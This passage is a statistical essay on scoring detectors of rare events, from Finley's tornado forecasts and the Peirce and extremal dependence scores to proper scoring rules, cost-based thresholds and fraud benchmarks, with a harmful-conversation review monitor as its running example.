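The Heidke skill score is the number of correct forecasts beyond those expected by chance, divided by the number a perfect forecaster would get beyond chance. Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts. Someone issuing 100 warnings at random, as many as he did, would have been right about 2,655.6 times on average, so his Heidke score is (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.36.

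The critical success index, or threat score, leaves out the correct negatives:

critical success index = a / (a + b + c).

The equitable threat score subtracts the hits expected by chance, (a + b)(a + c)/n, from both the top and bottom of that fraction, where n is the total number of cases.

The Peirce skill score is recall minus the false-positive rate, or H − F. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed it in 1884. According to a contemporary whom Ebert and Milne quote, he imagined that an infallible prophet made some of the forecasts and a man ignorant of the future made the rest. The score is the fraction of forecasts the prophet made. Finley's record is what we would expect if the prophet made 52% of the forecasts and the other man made the rest, issuing warnings at random in 5.5% of his.

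| | All forecasts | April | May, 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Equitable threat score | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The Peirce score ranks April first because of its higher recall. The other three rank the 8-hour forecasts for May first because they had far fewer false alarms. Two of those three add little to measures already in use. The equitable threat score equals Heidke / (2 − Heidke) and the critical success index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so they always rank forecasts in the same order as Heidke and F1, respectively.

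### Why the scores fade

A base rate can fall in two ways, and they affect the scores differently.

Events can grow rarer because harmless cases become more numerous while the detector and the harmful cases stay the same. Recall and the false-positive rate then don't change, so neither does the Peirce score. The monitor with a threshold of 70 has a Peirce score of 0.79 on any mix of traffic. Its critical success index is also 0.79 on a balanced test set but falls to 0.07 on the million conversations, and its Heidke score falls from 0.79 to 0.13.

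In the other, the definition of the event becomes stricter, for example from more than 5 mm of rain in six hours to more than 20 mm. Recall then usually falls as well. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, describe this with a simple model in which

recall ≈ κ × p^δ

for small base rates p, and the number of warnings per event settles at a constant β. Perfect forecasts have δ = 0. Random ones have δ = 1, because their recall is just the share of occasions on which they warn. For a forecaster in between, the Peirce score shrinks like κp^δ, Heidke like 2κp^δ/(1 + β), and both threat scores like κp^δ/(1 + β). All four tend to zero however skilful the forecaster is, unless δ is exactly zero.

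For a forecaster with κ = 1 and δ = 0.2 who issues as many warnings as there are events, the Peirce and Heidke scores are equal.

| Base rate | Recall | Peirce and Heidke | Critical success index | Equitable threat score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 40 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 450 |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2,200 |

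At a base rate of 0.01%, recall is almost 1,600 times what random warnings would achieve, compared with six times at 10%. The odds ratio, ad/(bc), reflects this growing advantage over chance, while the other scores fall toward zero, as if the forecaster were losing skill. Stephenson and colleagues warn that such scores give the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events.

### How fast recall falls

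Their remedy was to measure the exponent. The extreme dependency score is

2 ln p / ln(a/n) − 1 = (ln p − ln H) / (ln p + ln H).

In the model above it tends to (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. Stephenson and colleagues tried it on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. It settled at about 0.65 (δ = 0.21) for the Met Office's forecasts and about 0.35 (δ = 0.48) for forecasts that simply repeated the previous six hours. If the event became ten times rarer, the Met Office's forecasts would therefore keep about 60% of their recall, and the repeat forecasts would keep a third.

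The formula leaves out the number of false alarms, though. Finley scores 0.74, but he would have scored a perfect 1 if he had forecast a tornado on all 2,803 occasions. The score also changes with the base rate. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) gives an example in which the same forecasting system keeps a recall of 55% and a false-positive rate of 5%, but its extreme dependency score falls from 0.59 to 0.34 as the base rate rises from 10% to 30%.

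They replace the base rate with the false-positive rate, which gives the extremal dependence index:

(ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

A symmetric version stays the same if events and non-events swap names:

[ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

Finley's forecasts score 0.72 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. Both measures depend only on recall and the false-positive rate, and give random warnings a score of 0. In the example with the changing base rate, they stay at 0.67 and 0.71.

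An index of k corresponds to the ROC curve

recall = (false-positive rate)^γ, with γ = (1 − k)/(1 + k).

This is the power law that Li and Yu derived for heavy-tailed scores, with the constant c set to 1. Finley's γ is 0.16. If his forecasts followed this curve, cutting his false-positive rate tenfold to 0.26% would have lowered his recall from 55% to about 38%. With random warnings, recall would have fallen tenfold, as much as the false-positive rate. The area under such a curve (AUROC) is 1/(1 + γ), so the index equals 2·AUROC − 1. Finley's implied AUROC is 0.86.

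One operating point can't show whether the real curve has this shape. With only 51 tornadoes, Finley's index also has a standard error of about 0.05, so γ could lie anywhere between roughly 0.10 and 0.24.

Ferro and Stephenson also recommend calculating the indices only after adjusting the threshold so that there are as many warnings as events. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, but his forecasts have no underlying scores, so there is no threshold to adjust. The same is true of a monitor that returns only "block" or "allow". For such detectors, the index still summarises one operating point but is a weaker guide to behaviour in the tail, and the evaluator should report the ratio of warnings to events beside it.

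Small samples can also pull the scores of random warnings well below zero. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) examines a related logarithmic score, the symmetric extreme dependency score, which should be 0 for random warnings. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, random warnings average about −0.5, and it takes more than 25,000 cases to bring that average within 0.01 of zero. The average is so low because 20 random warnings for 20 events usually produce no hits, which gives a score of −1, while a single hit gives only 0.13. The extremal dependence index also drops to −1 when there are no hits, so it is unreliable when chance alone would produce very few hits.

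### Hedging and the case for Peirce

Hedging means issuing a forecast that differs from one's real belief in order to improve a score. The idea is hard to apply to yes-or-no warnings, because a forecaster who thinks a tornado has a 10% chance can't say so and must choose "yes" or "no". The best rule for choosing depends on the score. The best rule for accuracy is to warn when the risk exceeds 50%. Ferro and Stephenson show that the best rule for the extreme dependency score is to warn whenever the risk exceeds zero.

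The Peirce score is recall minus the false-positive rate. Flagging one more case with risk r adds r/(a + c) to expected recall and (1 − r)/(b + d) to the expected false-positive rate, so it raises the expected score whenever r exceeds the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor tuned for the Peirce score would therefore flag every conversation with a risk above 0.1%.

In 1992 Gandin and Murphy defined an "equitable" score by two requirements. All random and constant forecasts must have the same expected score, and the score must be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Hogan and colleagues confirm that only the Peirce score and its linear rescalings meet both requirements. They see little reason for the second, and without it the Heidke score also qualifies. The equitable threat score doesn't meet the first requirement, but its expected value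 for random forecasts is below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases.

Ebert and Milne reach the Peirce score by a different route. They set three conditions for a measure of skill at forecasting rare and severe events:

1. It must correct for successes due to chance. Accuracy and F1 don't.
2. It must judge forecasts against events, and not events against forecasts. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper and lists what he buys. If the list and the basket differ, the mistake is in the list. A forecaster is like the detective, so the numbers of events and non-events should be the fixed standard. Precision instead takes the warnings as its standard, which in their view rules out every score that includes it.
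3. It must count a miss as worse than a false alarm.

To illustrate the third condition, they compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The Heidke score is 0.62 for both, but the Peirce score is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Of the scores they survey, only the Peirce score meets all three conditions.

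The best warning threshold depends on which score is used. The avalanche method that counts similar past days issues a warning when enough of those days had avalanches. On Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest when the threshold is two days, and the Heidke score is highest when it is three. On Scottish data, the best thresholds are three days for Peirce and five for Heidke.

The weakness is in how the Peirce score meets the third condition. It can be written as

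1 − c/(a + c) − b/(b + d),

so each of Finley's misses costs 1/51 and each false alarm 1/2,752. A miss counts as much as 54 false alarms, and on the million conversations it counts as much as 999. These weights come from the base rate and have nothing to do with the damage a miss causes or the cost of a review. If harmless traffic doubled, the score would treat each miss as twice as serious relative to a false alarm, though nobody would be worse off from it.

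A forecaster who caught all 51 tornadoes but issued 1,200 false alarms would have a Peirce score of 0.56, higher than Finley's, despite a precision of only 4%. Finley's contemporary M. H. Doolittle complained in 1885 that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled". Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the Peirce score encourages more over-warning than the Heidke score, but they regard this as a merit for severe events. They treat how much over-warning is too much as a separate question.

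For the monitor with three thresholds, that question decides the ranking:

| Flag above | False alarms | Peirce | Heidke | Critical success index | Extremal dependence | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99,900 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 70 | 9,990 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 999 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The Peirce score and both extremal dependence indices favour the threshold that would give reviewers more flags than they could handle. The first of these indices reaches 1 for any detector with no misses, however many false alarms it raises. Ebert and Milne's second condition is reasonable for grading a forecaster's skill, but every flag creates work for an operator, and none of these three scores shows that burden when events are rare.

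### Scoring probabilities

A detector that outputs a probability of harm leaves the choice of threshold to the operator. The evaluator can then score the probabilities themselves. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each stated probability q once the outcome y is known, with y = 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Two common rules are

Brier score = (q − y)²,

logarithmic score = −ln q if harm occurs, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

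A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. For someone who believes the risk is r, the expected Brier score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r),

which is smallest at q = r. The absolute error |q − y| looks just as sensible but isn't proper. Its expected value is r + q(1 − 2r), so whenever the risk is below one half, the best answer is q = 0. Anyone who chose detectors for rare harm by absolute error would favour those that always report zero.

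Proper scores also shrink as events grow rarer. On the million conversations, a detector that gives every conversation a probability of 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.000999, which looks excellent even though the detector doesn't distinguish one conversation from another. A Brier score should therefore be reported with this baseline.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities differently. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, stating 1 in 100,000 adds about the same expected penalty as stating 2 in 1,000, because both are off by about 0.001. Under the logarithmic score, the hundredfold understatement adds about twelve times as much expected penalty as the twofold overstatement. The logarithmic score is better when an operator needs to distinguish remote risks from very remote ones, but it becomes infinite if even one harmful case was given a probability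 of zero.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people naturally ask who predicted it. However, judging forecasters only on the cases where disaster struck makes always predicting disaster the best strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, recall the Italian seismologists who went on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted them in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

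Lerch and colleagues show this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the predictable part and the size of the noise. A second knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. The third, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives each forecaster's mean absolute error and mean continuous ranked probability score, both of which are better when lower. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off.

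| Forecaster | Error, all cases | Error, largest 5% of outcomes | Probability score, all cases | Probability score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Knows only the overall distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This reversal happens only when the outcome is hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the best-informed forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases.

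Giving harmful cases extra weight causes a milder form of the same problem. If each harmful case counts w times as much as a harmless one, the probability that minimises the expected Brier or logarithmic score is no longer r but

q = wr / (wr + 1 − r).

For a conversation with a 0.1% risk and w = 999, the best-scoring report is 50%. A balanced test set has the same effect, because it keeps every harmful conversation and only one in 999 harmless ones. A monitor that reports accurate probabilities would then score worse than one that overstates the risk, unless the evaluator weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

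Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast, as Lerch and colleagues point out. About 10% of the conversations that a monitor rates at 10% risk should be harmful, and evaluators can check this even if reviewers read only flagged conversations.

### Weighting the tail without rewarding alarmism

When a detector forecasts an amount, such as the money a fraud will cost, proper rules can still concentrate on large values. Let G(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, g its density, and r the level above which outcomes matter. Lerch and colleagues compare three rules:

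- The threshold-weighted probability score adds up the Brier scores for cut-offs above r only: ∫ᵣ^∞ (G(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise.
- The censored likelihood score is −ln g(y) if the outcome exceeds r, and −ln G(r) if it doesn't.
- The conditional likelihood score is −ln[g(y)/(1 − G(r))] if the outcome exceeds r, and zero otherwise.

The first two penalise a false prediction of disaster because they also score the cases where nothing extreme happened. In the simulation, with r at the 95th percentile, the threshold-weighted scores were 0.018 for the best-informed forecaster, 0.019 for the one who knew only the overall distribution, and 0.575 for the extremist. These scores put the extremist back in last place but barely distinguish the other two forecasters.

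The conditional score is also proper, but Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, note that it depends only on the shape of the tail beyond r, not on the probability of exceeding r. A forecaster who puts the chance of a large loss at 50% can therefore score as well as one who correctly puts it at 0.1%, so the censored score is safer. A yes-or-no event has only one cut-off, so a threshold-weighted score is the same as the Brier score.

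Researchers disagree about whether weighting helps identify the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were often more likely to detect the better of two forecasts than tests based on weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this result when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, because the best test then uses the likelihood ratio over all the data, and discarding the ordinary cases wastes information. Holzmann and Klar reply that the purpose of weighting is to ignore performance outside the region of interest. A forecast that is accurate for large losses and poor for small ones can be the right choice for someone who insures only large losses, but it may do worse than another forecast on the ordinary score. Their argument is sound for that insurer, although weighting doesn't add any data about large losses.

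No scoring rule can verify a forecast arbitrarily far into the tail. Suppose losses follow a density g, but a forecaster states (1 − ε)g + εh, where h has a power-law tail. The stated density is never below (1 − ε)g, so the expected logarithmic score worsens by at most −ln(1 − ε), or about ε. If ε is one in a million, no realistic test would detect the difference. Yet if g is a standard normal distribution and h is a power law with exponent 3 starting at 1, the forecast probability of exceeding 10 standard deviations is about 10⁻⁹, more than a hundred trillion times too high. Brehmer and Strokorb proved more generally that proper scoring rules can't separate forecasts by properties such as the tail exponent. An evaluator can still compare forecasts for losses as large as those in the test data, but a good score is not evidence about much larger losses.

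## Choosing a detector when the measures disagree

Detectors A, B and C have the same AUROC, so AUROC can't be used to choose between them. The table below compares them and a fourth detector, D, on the million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. D works like C, except that a harmful conversation is ten times as likely as a harmless one to pass a high threshold, instead of five times. D's recall is therefore 10 times its false-positive rate until recall reaches 100%, at a false-positive rate of 10%, and its AUROC is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

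| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 10% | 82% | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| *At a false-positive rate of 0.1%:* | | | | |
| Recall | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Precision | 44% | 9% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 99.81% | 99.80% | 99.80% |
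| Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Peirce score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors rank A, B, D, C on every measure, including accuracy before it is rounded. The rankings must agree because all four detectors raise the same number of false alarms and every measure rises with the number of hits. Many disagreements between measures therefore disappear when an evaluator compares all the detectors at the same false-positive rate.

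Whether B or D is better still depends on the choice of rate. D beats B on AUROC, Spearman correlation and recall at 10%, while B beats D on average precision and on everything measured at 0.1%. Their ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 6%, where both have a recall of 60%. B catches more events below that rate, and D catches more above it.

### Putting a price on a miss

Costs can settle the choice between B and D. Suppose a conversation has a risk r of being harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − r) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and leaving it alone costs r × (cost of a miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

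r / (1 − r) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

The odds on the left equal the odds at the base rate, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the conversation's score. Dividing by the base-rate odds gives the rule:

flag when the likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p)/p.

At a base rate of 0.1%, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the operator should flag scores with a likelihood ratio above 9.99. If a miss is as bad as 300 false alarms, the cut-off falls to 3.33.

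Meteorologists use the same reasoning in the cost-loss model. Moving a picnic indoors costs C whether or not it rains, and rain on an outdoor picnic costs L. If the risk of rain is r, the expected loss from staying outdoors is rL, so moving is worthwhile when r is greater than C/L. A false alarm costs C, and a miss costs L − C more than a hit. If a review costs 1 and an undetected harmful conversation costs 101, a miss costs 100 more than a hit, and reviewers should read every conversation with a risk above 1/101, or about 1%.

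In the model, the precaution always works. If reviewers prevent only a share e of the harm in the conversations they read, the cost of a miss falls from L − C to eL − C. With L = 301 and C = 1, a miss costs 300 if reviewers prevent all the harm and about 119 if they prevent 40% of it.

An extended version of the model covers operators who can wait for more evidence. Suppose that stopping an AI agent now costs 1, stopping it after its next action costs 5 because more work is lost, and harm costs 100. There is a 10% chance that the next score will justify stopping. If it doesn't, there is still a 0.2% chance of harm. Waiting then costs

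0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 0.002 × 100 = 0.68

on average, less than the cost of stopping now. This assumes that the agent can't do the damage with its very next action.

### B against D

Suppose a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, and each detector uses the threshold that gives it the lowest total. B's best threshold is where its likelihood ratio reaches 9.99, at a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a recall of 36%. Its total is about 14,800 false alarms plus 642 misses at 100 each, or 79,000. D's likelihood ratio is 10 for the highest-scoring tenth of harmless traffic and zero below that, so flagging is only just worthwhile. D catches every harmful conversation but raises 99,900 false alarms, compared with a total of 100,000 for flagging nothing.

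The table gives the lowest possible cost of each detector per million conversations, in units of one false alarm:

| Cost of a miss | Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.99 | 20,000 | 79,000 | 100,000 | 99,900 |
| 300 | 3.33 | 60,000 | 179,000 | 199,800 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 200,000 | 365,000 | 199,800 | 99,900 |

B is the better choice if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and D is better if it is as bad as 300. The two are equally good at about 134. An operator who can't say exactly how many false alarms a miss is equivalent to may still know whether the number is well above or well below 134. The effectiveness of the reviewers can also change the choice. In the earlier example, the fall from 300 to 119 makes B better than D.

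A looked best at strict thresholds, but its expected loss is higher than D's once a miss is more than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, because A can't reliably detect the 20% of harmful conversations that look harmless. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad, A's expected loss is about the same as that of C, which had the worst recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. So neither the detector with the highest AUROC nor the one with the highest recall at that rate is right for every operator.

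The base rate affects the choice as much as the relative weight of misses and false alarms. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a miss still counts as much as 300 false alarms, the likelihood ratio required to flag a conversation rises to 33. D never reaches that ratio, so its operator should flag nothing, for a loss equivalent to 30,000 false alarms per million conversations. B's loss is about 27,700, which makes it the better choice again.

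Operators can sometimes use two detectors instead of choosing one. At a false-positive rate of 6%, B and D each catch 60% of harmful conversations. If the operator sends about half of the traffic, chosen at random, to B set to a 2.2% false-positive rate, and the rest to D set to 10%, the overall rate is still 6% but recall rises to 70%. Combining both scores for every conversation might do better still, depending on how much the two overlap.

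### When the budget is fixed

D's cost at 300 is low only if reviewers read the 100,900 conversations it flags per million. At 500 reviews a week each, that would take about 202 reviewers instead of the four assumed earlier. With four reviewers and thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, B misses 899 harmful conversations and D misses 990, so B is the better choice however much a miss costs.

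An alarm budget also implies how many false alarms a miss is worth. B's likelihood ratio is about 52 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the cost rule would put the threshold there if a miss cost 999/52, or about 19 false alarms. If the operator believes that a miss costs 300 false alarms, the budget is too small. The total cost is about 271,000 with four reviewers using B, compared with 99,900 with a full team using D. That difference favors adding reviewers or a cheaper automatic second stage, but it would not show up in a comparison of detectors at a fixed budget.

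### Twenty ways to detect fraud

Research on real data often compares measures without setting a cost. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2025), in *Why ROC-AUC Alone Is Insufficient for Highly Imbalanced Data*, tested 20 detectors on each of three datasets: card fraud (0.17% of cases positive), the location of proteins in yeast cells (1.35%) and high ozone levels (about 3%). They produced the 20 by training four kinds of classifier on the original data and on four versions with artificial positive examples added. SMOTE, the best-known way to make such examples, interpolates between real ones, and SVM-SMOTE and ADASYN are variants of it.

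On the fraud data, logistic regression trained without SMOTE's artificial examples raised 15 false alarms and missed 56 of 148 frauds. With SMOTE, it raised 2,019 false alarms and missed 18. Its AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.968, while its Matthews correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.23. Imani and colleagues conclude that AUROC hides failures and recommend the Matthews correlation and F2 as the main measures.

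But much of that fall probably comes from the threshold. The revised paper, *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026), says that thresholds stayed the same across all models. Training on extra artificial frauds tends to raise a classifier's scores, so more cases pass an unchanged threshold. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.708 to 0.705. This suggests that the highest-scoring cases were still in a reasonable order, and that a higher threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. The pattern is even clearer in the yeast data, where ADASYN increased logistic regression's false alarms from 1 to 142 but average precision stayed at 0.679.

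SMOTE led to 2,004 more false alarms but caught 38 more frauds, or about 53 extra false alarms for each extra fraud caught. A bank should prefer the SMOTE version to the original, despite its much lower Matthews correlation, if a missed fraud costs more than 53 false alarms. The same calculation works for any two published operating points.

Imani and colleagues quote a formula for expected cost from Elkan, which multiplies misses and false alarms by their costs and adds them up. The datasets came with no costs, so the comparison doesn't use it. Applying it to the published error counts shows which of the 20 detectors is cheapest at each price:

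| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest detector | False alarms | Misses | AUROC | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Random forest, original data | 5 | 35 | 0.934 | 0.855 |
| 1 to 1.8 | CatBoost, original data | 7 | 33 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| 1.8 to 16 | Random forest, SVM-SMOTE | 18 | 27 | 0.933 | 0.843 |
| 16 to 216 | CatBoost, SVM-SMOTE | 50 | 25 | 0.954 | 0.768 |
| 216 to 308 | Logistic regression, SVM-SMOTE | 481 | 23 | 0.936 | 0.416 |
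| 308 to 2,288 | Logistic regression, SMOTE | 2,019 | 18 | 0.968 | 0.227 |
| Over 2,288 | Logistic regression, ADASYN | 6,595 | 16 | 0.968 | 0.126 |

Random forest and CatBoost both combine many decision trees. The detector with the highest Matthews correlation has the lowest weighted error total only if a miss counts as 1 to 1.8 false alarms. F2, which counts a miss as four false alarms, ranks the random forest with SVM-SMOTE first, and that detector has the lowest total when a miss counts as 1.8 to 16 false alarms. The two detectors tied for the highest AUROC, 0.976, never have the lowest total, though both come close. The exact ranges are unreliable, because some neighbouring rows differ by only two frauds and a change of threshold would alter every row. But they do show how little weight the recommended measures give to misses.

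The same problem affects the H-measure, which Imani and colleagues recommend because it takes costs into account. It averages the expected cost over many possible cost ratios, using a weight for each:

H = 1 − L/L_max, with L = ∫ [(1 − p) × c × false-positive rate + p × (1 − c) × miss rate] u(c) dc.

Here c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, both error rates are taken at the best threshold for that c, and L_max is the worst possible loss. The usual choice for the weights u(c) is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where the two errors cost the same. Only about 0.03% of its weight falls on cases where a miss costs more than 100 times as much as a false alarm. The paper calls this choice neutral, but an operator who thinks a miss costs 300 times as much should use other weights or calculate the cost at that ratio.

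Imani and colleagues also ranked the 20 detectors by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

| | Fraud | Yeast | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and Matthews correlation | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| AUROC and average precision | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Matthews correlation and F2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A tau of 0.05 means that two measures rank about 52% of pairs of detectors in the same order, hardly more than chance. The second row is the best evidence that the choice of measure matters, since neither AUROC nor average precision depends on the threshold. On the fraud data, they agree on about two thirds of pairs. The other two datasets have only 6 and 17 positive cases in their test sets, so their rankings are very noisy. The close agreement between the Matthews correlation and F2 doesn't show that either is right, because both depend on the same threshold.

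Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, also find AUROC insufficient for imbalanced clinical data, even after rebalancing. They recommend reporting per-class results and macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The per-class results are useful, but macro-F1 must be interpreted carefully when events are rare. The monitor with a threshold of 70 has a macro-F1 of 0.57, while one that never flags anything has 0.50, because a near-perfect F1 on harmless conversations adds almost 0.5 to the average.

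### How rarity drives the measures apart

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* calculates AUROC, average precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation for every combination of recall and false-positive rate, using the anomaly rates of ten benchmark test sets. The four measures rise and fall together when anomalies make up 10% to 28% of cases. They diverge when anomalies make up 5.77% or less, and AUROC and F1 agree least.

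This calculation uses the benchmarks' anomaly rates but not the scores of any real detector. It also gives equal weight to every combination of rates, although only 1% of them have a false-positive rate below 1%. It therefore shows that the measures can disagree more when events are rare, but not how often they disagree about detectors people might use.

Whether defects are rare can depend on whether one counts images or pixels. In VisA, an image dataset for factory inspection, 55.5% of test images show a defect, but only 0.61% of pixels belong to one. Two measures might therefore rank detectors the same way on finding defective products but differently on locating the defects.

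The paper also rescales the Matthews correlation to run from 0 to 1, so random flagging scores 0.5 instead of 0. On that scale, B's 0.10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1% becomes 0.55. A reader who compares a rescaled value with an ordinary one could mistake a useless detector for a good one.

### A simulator and a real plant

An evaluator often has to choose a detector using data from a different system than the one it will monitor. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested whether such a choice carries over, comparing 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on records from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered the recorded sensor readings and commands to imitate cyberattacks, such as a slowly drifting sensor or an oscillating flow. Seven kinds of disturbance could be applied to both plants, each at four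 levels of severity.

Blakely fixed the alarm budget before seeing any results. Each plant produces a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. Recall is the share of altered readings that a detector flags, not the share of attacks it detects.

Recall on the simulator was a poor guide to recall on the real plant. At the second level of severity and a 0.1% budget, the best of the classical statistical detectors caught every altered reading in six of the seven shared disturbances on the simulator, and in five on the real plant. For the flow oscillation, the best classical recall fell from 100% to 6%. The neural networks did worse than the classical detectors on the real plant, where their best recall for any disturbance was 12%. The two plants are different processes, so it is unclear how much of the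 drop is due to simulation.

The ranking of the detectors carried over better, at least in part. Kendall's tau between the rankings on the two plants was 0.56 by AUROC and 0.54 by recall at the 0.1% budget. At that budget, about 22% of pairs of detectors changed order between plants. Because there were so few detectors, Blakely claims only that the association is positive, not that it is statistically significant. These figures compare rankings by the same measure across plants, so they don't show whether AUROC and recall at the 0.1% budget would rank the same detector first on either plant.

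Changing the kind of attack changed the ranking of detectors more than changing the plant did. Between two disturbances on the same plant, the median tau was 0.42 for the real plant and 0.48 for the simulator, compared with 0.60 between plants for the same disturbance. For example, a detector that looks for sudden changes from one reading to the next had a perfect AUROC on four disturbances at the real plant. Its AUROC was 0.50 when an attack shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between readings stayed the same. It was about 0.44 when an attack froze sensors at false values, because a frozen sensor varies less than a healthy one. A detector that compares the levels of the readings caught the frozen sensors with an AUROC of 1.00. An average over all attacks would hide these failures, and an operator might do better to run both detectors than to pick the one with the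 higher average.

Another detector, PCMCI+, produced only about 11 distinct scores for some 11,500 normal readings. That is enough to calculate an AUROC, but it leaves few thresholds to choose from at a tight budget. Blakely therefore ranked PCMCI+ by AUROC and left it out of the rankings at fixed budgets. The study also reports recall at the last point of the ROC curve within the budget, without interpolating.

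Detectors with the same false-positive rate could also create different amounts of work. One of the neural networks gave about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each reading. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the network would raise a false alarm about once a week, while the other detector would raise three a day. An evaluator who wants to compare detectors at the same workload should fix the number of false alarms per day rather than the false-positive rate per decision.

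### Estimating how much harm there is

Some operators want to know how common harm is and don't need to find each case. The share of traffic that a monitor flags isn't the base rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rearranging the formula for the expected number of flags gives

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

With a threshold of 70, the monitor flags 1.079% of the million conversations. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 1% and dividing by 0.79 gives the correct base rate of 0.1%.

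The result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1.1% and the operator assumes 1%, the estimated base rate is 0.23%, more than twice the real figure. If the true rate is 0.9%, the estimate is negative. A relative error of e in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by about

e / (recall / false-positive rate − 1).

Only the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate appears in this formula, so a detector with low recall can be the best one for counting. At the threshold of 90, the ratio is 500 instead of 80, and the same 10% errors give estimates of 0.08% and 0.12%. D can catch every harmful conversation, but it is useless for counting them because its ratio never exceeds 10. A 10% error then shifts the estimate by 1.1 percentage points, eleven times the base rate. Having people label a weighted sample avoids assuming a false-positive rate.

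### Matching the measure to the decision

The best detector for blocking can differ from the best one for review, even on the same traffic. If wrongly blocking a user does ten times as much damage as an unnecessary review, a miss that does as much damage as 300 unnecessary reviews is equivalent to only 30 wrongful blocks. B's errors then do less total damage than D's when the detector is used for blocking, but D's do less when it is used for review, provided there are enough reviewers.

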